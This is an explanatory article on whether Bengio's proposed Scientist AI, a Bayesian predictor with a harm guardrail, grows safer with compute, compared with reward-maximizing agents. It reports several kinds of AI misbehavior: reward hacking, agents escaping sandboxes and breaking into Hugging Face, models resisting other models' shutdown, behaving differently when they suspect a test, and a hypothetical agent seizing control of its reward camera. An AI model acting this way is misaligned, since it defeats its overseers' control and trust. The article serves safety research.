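# Does More Compute Make a Bayesian Scientist AI Safer?

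## Bayesian prediction, agents and the Scientist AI proposal

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a 2018 Turing Award winner, conceived it, and LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025, is developing it. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents, which are systems that plan and act for themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that agents become riskier as they become more capable, whereas a Scientist AI would become safer as its developers used more compute (calculation) on it. The proposal bases the system's target on Bayesian statistics, a method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence.

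### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a café closes without warning on about one weekday in ten. Someone walking there on a Tuesday, knowing nothing else, should assign a 10% probability to its being closed. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data. From across the street, they see that the windows are dark. The windows are dark on 95% of mornings when the café is closed and on 5% of mornings when it is open, because the owner is slow to switch on the lights. These two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation under each hypothesis.

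Closed with dark windows has probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Open with dark windows has probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The first is about 68% of their total, so the probability of "closed" has risen from 10% to 68%. This new figure is the posterior. For a hypothesis h and data D, the general rule is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration.

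The prior and the data completely determine the answer, so the walker's wish for coffee doesn't affect it. The answer can still mislead, because the café is open on about a third of such mornings. Thinking longer about the same dark windows wouldn't change the 68%, which would change only with new data, such as a sign on the door.

The calculation takes one line when there are only two hypotheses. A Scientist AI would need to do it for any statement that natural language can express, over all the possible explanations of an enormous dataset. No computer can compute that sum exactly, so LawZero wants a neural network to approximate it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses P_0 for the prior, D_n for a dataset of n observations, P_n for the resulting posterior, and Q for the predictor, the trained network whose answers should match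 P_n. More compute can bring Q closer to P_n but cannot improve P_n, which depends on the prior and the data.

### Training toward a posterior

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower one number, the training objective. Much about the finished network depends on what that number measures.

Developers usually train large language models in two stages. The network first learns to assign probabilities to the next word of human-written text. Then, in reinforcement learning, developers score the model's responses and adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more common. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio argued that both stages give models goals that no designer chose. In his view, imitating people passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding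 a model for results gives it reasons to do things that nobody requested. His example was models that disobey instructions to protect other models from shutdown. Bengio thinks imitation of people, who protect their own kind, explains this more easily than reward does, since the model gains nothing obvious. That is an inference about causes, and he added that nobody has a guarantee that current methods will fail.

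The Scientist AI would use a different objective. Its predictor receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor returns 0.05. A language model also assigns probabilities to those words, but its probabilities measure how often such words follow one another in text.

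The true posterior isn't available to compare with the network's output, so the objective has to work indirectly. LawZero wants a quantity, J, that the network can lower by explaining the data better and by removing contradictions among its probabilities, such as assigning a higher probability to "rain and wind" than to "rain". The design requires J to reach zero only where Q equals P_n. In the interview, Bengio described that endpoint as the predictor that fits the data and has a short description, which is a Bayesian form of the scientist's preference for simple theories. Apart from the objective and data preparation, he expects to reuse the tools behind current models, including their network architectures and the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps.

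### Agents and predictors

An agent selects its outputs to bring about outcomes. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A kitchen scale has almost no affordances, because it can only display a weight. A chess engine is goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing. Their subtlest example is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. It has no preference if it only fits its probabilities to the labels it has seen, but it acquires one if its designer counts one class double. *The Scientist AI* proposes restricting affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence as much as possible.

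A predictor in this sense can know a great deal about agents. It can forecast what a liar will say without lying, just as a criminologist can study fraud without committing it. A problem arises when the predictor can affect what it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict a defeat and then throw the match. An AI system that benefited from accurate forecasts, and whose forecasts people acted on, could similarly use those forecasts to bring about the outcomes it predicted.

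LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, which never favors a predictor for what would happen in the world if its answers were released. Training compares the network's probabilities only with a fixed dataset. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and stops developers from choosing among saved versions of the network by checking how their forecasts turned out after release. Developers may record those results and add them to the dataset for a later training run, where they count as ordinary observations. The predictor may also answer questions about the effects of its own answers, provided those effects never feed back into its training.

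### The layout of the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a pipeline with three stages:

raw sources → contextualized dataset → predictor → scaffold with guardrail → answer or refusal

The first stage, contextualization, rewrites the data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". Suppose the walker never sees the café windows but meets a neighbor who says that the café is closed. The neighbor says this on 90% of closed days and, by mistake, on 30% of open days. Recording the remark as the fact "the café is closed" would treat the closure as certain, whereas a reader who records it as "the neighbor said the café is closed" can apply Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of closure from 10% to only 25%.

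Contextualization would treat nearly all human writing as communication acts, records that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. It would keep plain factual form for direct measurements, program outputs, proven mathematics, and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. These hypotheses are latent variables, which nobody observes directly but which help explain what people do observe. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained to imitate that text would repeat the claim, while one trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people making it and would not necessarily treat it as true.

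Most subjects outside mathematics and the sciences offer few verified facts to learn from, so the network could in principle learn the factual form on theorems and measurements and then misapply it to politics or psychology. To address this, LawZero adds a requirement during training. Whenever the data include "A wrote X", the candidate explanations must include "X is true", and the network must give that statement a probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that this carries the factual form over to new subjects, and they list that assumption among those that experiments must check.

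In the second stage, the predictor answers questions. It can answer in one pass through the network, which is fast but may be incoherent on unfamiliar questions. It can also work with a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question, such as a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several such explanations to reach its answer. The design tolerates misleading arguments from the Explainer because the predictor evaluates them.

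The last stage is the scaffold, ordinary code that people can inspect, which calls the predictor and determines how its answers are used. It also applies the guardrail, which withholds an output when the predicted increase in harm passes a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the user receives it and if the user receives nothing. The first probability is 30%, far too high for a toxin, so the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead of an answer.

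The formal version of the rule compares odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. LawZero doesn't give the probability of harm if the system stays silent, but suppose it is 1%. The odds of harm are then about 0.01 without the answer and 0.43 with it, roughly 42 times higher. The guardrail takes the logarithm of that ratio and compares it with a threshold, α, that the designers choose in advance. The same check can cover the actions of other AI systems. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the scaffold allows or blocks the action.

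In this arrangement, one network both answers the question and estimates how dangerous its answer is. If the network consistently underestimated harm, the guardrail would be ineffective. The theorem at the center of LawZero's safety case concerns how likely training is to produce such a network.

A scaffold can also turn a predictor into an agent by using it to estimate the probability that each available action will achieve the user's goal, then carrying out the action with the highest probability. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to build such an agent after the guardrail, using a modified form of training that he expects to carry similar guarantees. He conceded that his earlier presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic part. He also warned that an agent much smarter than its guardrail can search for unusual cases that the guardrail gets wrong, as people do when they jailbreak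 a chatbot. Part of his proposed solution is to have the predictor estimate how much to trust its own probabilities, so that the system can reject questions on which it is unreliable. The 2026 safety case does not cover agentic scaffolds.

### From a blog post to a funded laboratory

Bengio set out an early version of the idea in a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The bounds are estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm, and they would become more trustworthy as compute grew.

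The February 2025 paper turned the idea into a research plan, without equations. Its Scientist AI had two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues named three uses for the system: helping human scientists, guarding against unsafe agents, and assisting research on how to build even more capable AI safely.

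LawZero followed in June 2025, growing out of Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio also founded. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that LawZero began with US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" over the past year.

In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts an estimator and a generator, which roughly correspond to the later Predictor and Explainer. The formal safety case came out in mid-2026, and Bengio and colleagues revised it in July. It is the first of these papers to support the safety argument with a theorem, and it narrows the subject to the predictor.

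On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had jointly committed up to CAD $300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), a report by the technology outlet BetaKit, adds that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two data center companies, Hypertec and 5C.

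The Scientist AI's design is much more advanced than its implementation. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization, which every later step depends on, only as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm for meeting them. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale, and that much remained to be done. In November 2026 LawZero's *Research* page still described the system as something the organization was building toward. The page listed no released Scientist AI and three papers, two of which were the 2025 plan and the March overview. The third reported experiments that tested whether existing language models of 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

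## What the claim says and which premises it needs

The claim that more compute makes a Scientist AI safer rests on argument for now, because there is no finished system to measure. Bengio and colleagues state it most plainly in their 2025 research plan, which describes the system as growing "safer and more accurate with additional computing power". This could mean that the system gets safer with every increase in compute, or only that it is safe once fully trained. A proof that the fully trained system is safe would not cover a partly trained one.

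### Five readings of the claim

Let "danger" stand for the probability that deploying the system with its guardrail causes a specified harm that would not have happened if the system had stayed silent. Suppose too that the designers have fixed the highest danger they will accept. The claim then has five readings:

- Safe in the limit: as compute grows without end, danger settles at or below the accepted level.
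- Safer on the whole: from any starting amount of compute, a large enough increase lowers danger for good, even if smaller increases raise it.
- Monotone safety: every increase in compute leaves the system at least as safe as before.
- Safer than an agent: at any given amount of compute, a Scientist AI is less dangerous than a reward-maximizing agent that uses the same amount.
- Never above a ceiling: at no stage does danger exceed the accepted level.

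Invented figures make the differences easier to see. Suppose the designers accept a danger of at most 1%.

| Units of compute | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the predictor | 0.4% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Danger of the agent | 1% | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The predictor is less dangerous than the agent in every column. If its danger keeps falling toward 0.1%, it is also safe in the limit and safer on the whole. But it lacks monotone safety, because going from 1 unit of compute to 100 made it more dangerous, and at 100 units it exceeded the ceiling. A developer who ran out of money at 100 units would have a system whose danger was three times the accepted level. A predictor whose danger stayed at 0.5% however much compute it had would never exceed the ceiling, but more compute would not make it safer.

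### What Bengio and LawZero have claimed

The earliest version of the claim concerned knowing the risk more than reducing it. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio wrote that he wanted a method in which "we obtain greater assurances about safety" as computational resources increase. The method would block an action if any plausible theory of the world predicted serious harm from it.

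Suppose a company wants to spray a new pesticide. The posterior gives 90% to a theory that the pesticide is harmless and 10% to a theory that it has a 20% chance of poisoning the water supply. The harmful theory contributes 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the spraying. A poorly trained network might give the harmful theory only 1%, which would reduce its contribution to 0.2% and let the spraying go ahead. More compute can improve safety here by giving the network more chances to find a theory it has underweighted. Bengio considered such omissions the most serious kind of error, because a network that learns from theories it generates will seldom generate one to which it already gives very low probability.

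He expected the guarantees to "converge to an exact upper bound on risk" as compute and algorithms improved, which is a claim about the limit. An exact bound can still be high, and then the system is safe only if it refuses to act.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues made claims of different strengths. They offered "hard safety guarantees asymptotically", meaning in the limit. Elsewhere they looked for ways in which more compute "would generally increase safety", and "generally" fits the reading that the system becomes safer on the whole. Their most sweeping remark was that with larger networks "we will always get improvements in performance". That sounds monotone, but it concerns performance rather than safety, and they conceded shortly afterwards that finite compute leaves "room for unexpected behavior".

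They also contrasted the Scientist AI with current systems, which they think become more prone to deception as compute grows. Even if both trends are real, they don't settle which system is safer at a given amount of compute. The Scientist AI could start out more dangerous and become the safer system only after enough compute is added.

Bengio came closest to claiming monotone safety in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that because the objective penalizes departures from the posterior, "you're always pushed away from bad behaviour". But that push acts on J, and a lower J does not necessarily mean less danger. He described the guarantee more carefully, as a vanishingly small probability of harm, and added that it is not 100%.

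In the interview, Bengio also makes a prediction that experiments could refute. He hopes that if LawZero continues training an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective, the model will improve on deception tests as the training goes on. He acknowledges that the mathematical guarantees would not apply to such a model, because they require training from scratch. In another planned experiment, which is closer to the comparison with agents, LawZero would train a model of under 10 billion weights from scratch and compare its honesty and capability with those of an existing open model of the same size trained on the same data.

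The 2026 safety case is more exact. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues derive safety in the limit from two assumptions: that the predictor converges to the posterior, and that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Their main theorem sets a ceiling, at every step of training, on the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of harm too far even when deployed behind the guardrail. They do not claim monotone safety, and they note that even the predictor's error rate "need not decrease monotonically" while data or compute is finite.

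The paper describes safety and accuracy as "jointly supported". The public statement that accompanied it, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), goes further and says that "accuracy and safety reinforce one another", with no trade-off between them. The theorem doesn't establish this, because its ceiling is as high at the last step of training as at the first, however accurate the predictor becomes. The stronger claim rests on an informal argument that a predictor could cause serious harm only by misjudging danger across many answers, and that the objective penalizes such misjudgments. LawZero says its case depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The case also excludes deliberate misuse and isolated honest mistakes.

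### The argument in five premises

Behind all these wordings is one line of reasoning, which has five premises:

1. The training objective J has a single optimum, the posterior P_n.
2. More compute brings the predictor Q nearer to that optimum.
3. The posterior is non-agentic and safe to deploy behind the guardrail.
4. When J is close to zero, the predictor's answers to safety questions are close to the posterior's.
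5. None of the predictors on the way to the optimum is dangerous.

Premise 1 is a specification that any working version of J must meet. Uniqueness matters because, if two sets of answers scored equally well, something other than the evidence would have to determine which one the predictor gives, and Bengio and colleagues worry that this could be a hidden goal. They name one exception, which arises when the condition x is impossible. The conditional probability P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x) is then 0/0, so any answer fits. If a user asks how likely a café is to serve coffee given that it is both open and closed, the predictor can return any number without penalty. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject such questions.

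Premise 2 has a weak form, in which the predictor gets there eventually, and a strict form, in which every increase in compute brings it nearer. Bengio and colleagues assume the weak form. Write Q_t for the predictor after t steps of training. They assume that there is a margin δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that the share of questions in actual use with

|Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t

also shrinks to zero. The assumption includes no rate, so a developer could not use it to work out how much compute would bring the error down to, say, one percentage point.

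Premise 3 combines two claims, and one can be true when the other is false, since a predictor without goals may still fail to recognize a hazard. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior meets their formal test of indifference to consequences, but they assume that the posterior is safe to deploy. They write this assumption as a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe, where a_H is how much a whole deployment raises the log-odds of the harm H, as the posterior estimates them, and A_safe is the largest rise the designers will allow.

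Premise 4 is needed because J combines a vast number of answers into one figure. Suppose J is the average squared error over a million questions, 100 of which concern a certain toxin. A network that puts the probability of harm 0.3 too low on all 100, and answers everything else perfectly, has a J of only 0.000009. LawZero's design therefore requires training to give safety questions at least a minimum share of the weight.

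Premise 5 can refer to the steps within one training run, during which developers can keep the unfinished network isolated. It can also refer to a series of finished systems, each larger than the last and available to the public. The theorem in the safety case covers the steps of a single run. A larger network has a different range of possible starting points, so LawZero would have to establish the ceiling again for each new size.

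### Which premises each reading needs

| Reading | Premises | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in the limit | 1, 2 (weak form), 3, and 4 as J approaches zero | None |
| Safer on the whole | 1, 2 (weak form), and 4 as J approaches zero | The posterior is less dangerous than every predictor before it |
| Monotone safety | 1, 2 (strict form) and 4 | No step toward the posterior ever raises danger |
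| Safer than an agent | 1 to 4, with 4 holding at the amount of compute in question | An agent with the same compute is more dangerous |
| Never above a ceiling | 3 and 5 | None |

Safety in the limit does not depend on premise 5, because a dangerous stage along the way would not change the endpoint. Bengio and colleagues offer safety in the limit as a fallback for readers who reject the extra condition their theorem requires.

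Whether the system becomes safer overall depends partly on its job. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that not much evil can come from a randomly initialized network, one that has not been trained. If so, a predictor that only answers questions is almost harmless at the start, and training can hardly make it safer. But an untrained guardrail for another AI system recognizes dangerous actions no better than chance, so training it can remove a great deal of danger. The claim that compute improves safety is therefore easier to defend for the guardrail than for the predictor.

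Monotone safety is the most demanding reading. In the pesticide example, suppose that an early network assigns almost no probability to the true theory about the water supply but a high probability to a false theory, that the pesticide causes blindness. It therefore blocks the spraying. If more compute lowers the probability of the false theory before it raises that of the true one, the network approves the spraying in the meantime. Its decision is then worse even though its probabilities are more accurate. Bengio observed in 2024 that false theories of harm make a guardrail more cautious than it should be, which implies that discarding them can remove protection.

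The ceiling does not depend on premise 2. A network that learned nothing from training could stay below it forever, so this reading offers no reason to add compute. The ceiling does depend on premise 3, though less obviously. The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands, which are sets of predictors with nearly the same J, and it is informative only if dangerous predictors are rare in every band. If the posterior were dangerous, most of its close neighbors would probably be dangerous too, and the ceiling would be useless in the band where training should end.

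The comparison with agents also depends on how dangerous agents are. Even proving all five premises would not settle it, because an agent with little compute might be as harmless as the predictor.

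## Why more compute is said to make reward-maximizing agents riskier

The case for preferring a Scientist AI to an agent rests largely on the expectation that agents become more dangerous as they are scaled up. Bengio gave his reasons in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), after a run of incidents that year in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks. He wrote that a system that learned by trial and error behaves as if it were searching for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and "a larger model, trained longer, searches better". If the rewards in training differ from what the developers meant, a better search finds more ways to exploit the difference. Bengio calls these ideas hypotheses, but he expects misbehavior to become more severe unless developers change how they train their models.

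### How optimization exploits a flawed reward

A reward is a number that stands in for what the designers want. Asking people to judge every response a network gives during training would cost too much, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then adjust the first network to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, but a search for the highest scores mostly finds responses that it scores too high.

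Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Measured from the average,

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and error vary equally, responses that score 4 points above average are really only 2 points better. The score exaggerates the gain, but more optimization still helps. True quality falls only if the errors get worse as the responses become more extreme. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, which stops being true when answers run on for pages. Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues expect that extreme responses caused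 most of the decline in their experiments.

### Measurements of over-optimization

Those experiments are four years old and used models of the GPT-3 generation, but researchers still build on them. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. After the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion weights against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the language model and selects the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights.

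They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score. The fitted curves are

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that differ between the methods. Roughly, a determines how fast quality rises at first and b how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. As an invented example, take best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.25. Quality peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 responses per question. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve also has a peak, at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000,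 then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

The effect of more compute depended on how Gao and colleagues used it. Optimizing further against a fixed proxy lowered true quality after the peak. A larger proxy gave better results because its b was smaller. Enlarging the language model changed little, though they compared only two sizes. The model with 6 billion weights gained less than the smaller one, but it peaked at almost the same distance, and the proxy overstated its gains by almost the same amount. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

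The problem remains even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The curve fit quality, as measured by GPT-4's judgments, with half the error of a quadratic.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In an idealized model, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

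σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The square-root-of-logarithm shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may do harm. To double the K that the data can support, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, and compute cannot substitute for them.

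Another set of experiments, which used small networks in simulators, gave clearer evidence of larger agents exploiting flawed rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task. Under five of the nine rewards, more capable agents achieved less of what the designers wanted.

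In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because some people never reached their destinations. The behavior changed suddenly at a certain network size, as it did under three of the other rewards, so a developer who extrapolated from smaller networks would not have predicted the change.

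The other four rewards caused no such decline. In one Riverraid task that rewarded surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks also scored more points in the actual game. What counts as harm is also sometimes debatable. The larger insulin-dosing agents reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count these agents as misaligned because they used more insulin, and the study took the true goal to be low cost to the patient.

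### Agents that control their own reward

In all these experiments, the reward measured the wrong thing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could be dangerous even if the reward measured the right thing. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera reads.

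In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. It could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and the reward would match the paper. From then on, it would choose actions that keep a 1 in front of the camera. Asteroids or meddling humans would always pose some risk, so the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would leave no energy for people to live on.

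Cohen went through the argument's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intended.
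4. Experiments cost it little reward.
5. Some course of action open to it would secure lasting control of the reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some agents don't meet all of the argument's assumptions. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than any hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, so the program would have no reason to test the alternative. An agent that plans for only its next few rewards would lose too much of the reward it cares about by experimenting. Cohen has also designed an agent to violate the assumption about rational planning.

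More compute should help an agent form hypotheses, plan and win contests. It has less bearing on the agent's initial bias and on how much the agent gives up by experimenting, which depend heavily on the task and the design. The argument also implies a threshold more than a steady rise in danger. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that if an agent did anything alarming before it was able to take over the world, people would shut it down, so tampering would be a poor way for a weaker agent to earn reward. Good behavior by today's agents therefore doesn't count against the argument, but this also makes the argument hard to test in advance.

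He doubts that other agents could act as guards, because the advanced agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. A guardrail without goals would gain nothing from such an offer, which is one attraction of using a predictor as the guardrail.

The interviewer asked Cohen about the alignment researcher Alex Turner's objection that reward is not the optimization target. Training uses reward to select among networks, but nothing guarantees that the selected network represents reward, let alone pursues it. Cohen replied that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another must work out from its observations what counts as success in each. He defines reward as whatever observations the agent uses for this, and the agent can interfere with them. He would describe an agent that "just wants to win at chess" as having an enormous bias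 toward the intended hypothesis. His reply is convincing for agents that must discover their goals as they go, but it leaves open how strong a bias training produces in agents with a narrow, familiar task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That resembles the first step in Cohen's story, though a single incident cannot show to what extent compute contributed.

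### Recent evidence on scale

Newer studies disagree about scale, partly because they vary different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) examines reward training itself by comparing two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical multi-step tasks involving tools. Reinforcement learning after the initial training was associated with substantially more reward hacking, or earning the reward by gaming the task.

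Results for model size are less consistent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares a smaller and a larger model in each of two families, gpt-oss and Qwen3.6, under pressure to meet performance targets. In one family, the larger model behaved worse than the smaller one, reading the source code of its tools and exploiting settings that the smaller model left alone. The larger model in the other family behaved better, recognizing that meeting the target would be unethical, illegal or unsafe and refusing to do it.

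Cohen's argument also requires an agent to pursue its goal consistently over a long time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' errors are consistent. If a model is asked a question 30 times, giving the same wrong answer each time shows bias, while giving various wrong answers shows high variance. They define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. Incoherence rose the longer models reasoned or acted in science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

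Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This weakens the case for expecting a single-minded agent that guards its camera. But incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even while systematic errors become more harmful, and they conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important. The frontier models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

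In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) argues that researchers should measure each risk separately. He models the effort needed to bring a risk below a fixed level as a power of model size. An exponent below 1 means the effort grows more slowly than the model. For Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions. At 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times as much corrective training. However, the exponents rose toward 1 among the larger models. The result for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was too uncertain to classify.

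Canale's survey of earlier work finds trends in both directions for most risks. Its evidence on reward hacking consists of the 2022 and 2024 experiments on flawed rewards and over-optimization. His pilot did not measure reward hacking, and he makes no claim about frontier models.

In a recent test, a newer, more capable agent misbehaved much less often than its predecessor, which goes against the claim that agents get worse as they become more capable. In November 2026, Anthropic tested its new Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

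The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because successive models can also differ in their data, rewards and safety training. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, crossed the boundary in 3.3% of scenarios, which suggests that the two newer models share some improvement in training. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in a separate test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. The crossing rates also don't measure how severe the misbehavior is, which is what Bengio's prediction concerns.

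### Reward training can also have a single optimum

The Scientist AI proposal contrasts a predictor that settles on one posterior with an agent that keeps pushing its reward higher. Much reward training doesn't fit that picture, because developers penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Let π be the probabilities that the model gives to responses, π₀ the probabilities it started with, and r(x) the reward for response x. Training then maximizes

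average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the price of drifting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting model acts as the prior, and exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π* is the only optimum. The training goal can be written in terms of π* as β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are identical, so no other model achieves the maximum.

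In the example of the café with dark windows, a model might start by answering "closed" 68% of the time and "open" 32%, which matches the posterior. A rater who wants coffee awards 2 points for "open" and none for "closed". With β = 1, "open" has weight 0.32 × e² ≈ 2.4 and "closed" has weight 0.68, so at the optimum the model answers "open" 78% of the time. More compute brings the model closer to 78% but not past it. Halving β moves the optimum to 96%. Without the penalty, the model always answers "open", an example of what Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse.

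Having a single optimum therefore doesn't distinguish a Scientist AI from an agent. Korbak and colleagues separate two ways to fail. Designers can choose the wrong target, or training can miss the target they chose. Compute helps only with the second. In the café example the target is wrong, and each step from 32% toward 78% makes the model less accurate. The penalty limits this damage without correcting the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty affected the gold score the same way as stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen distance.

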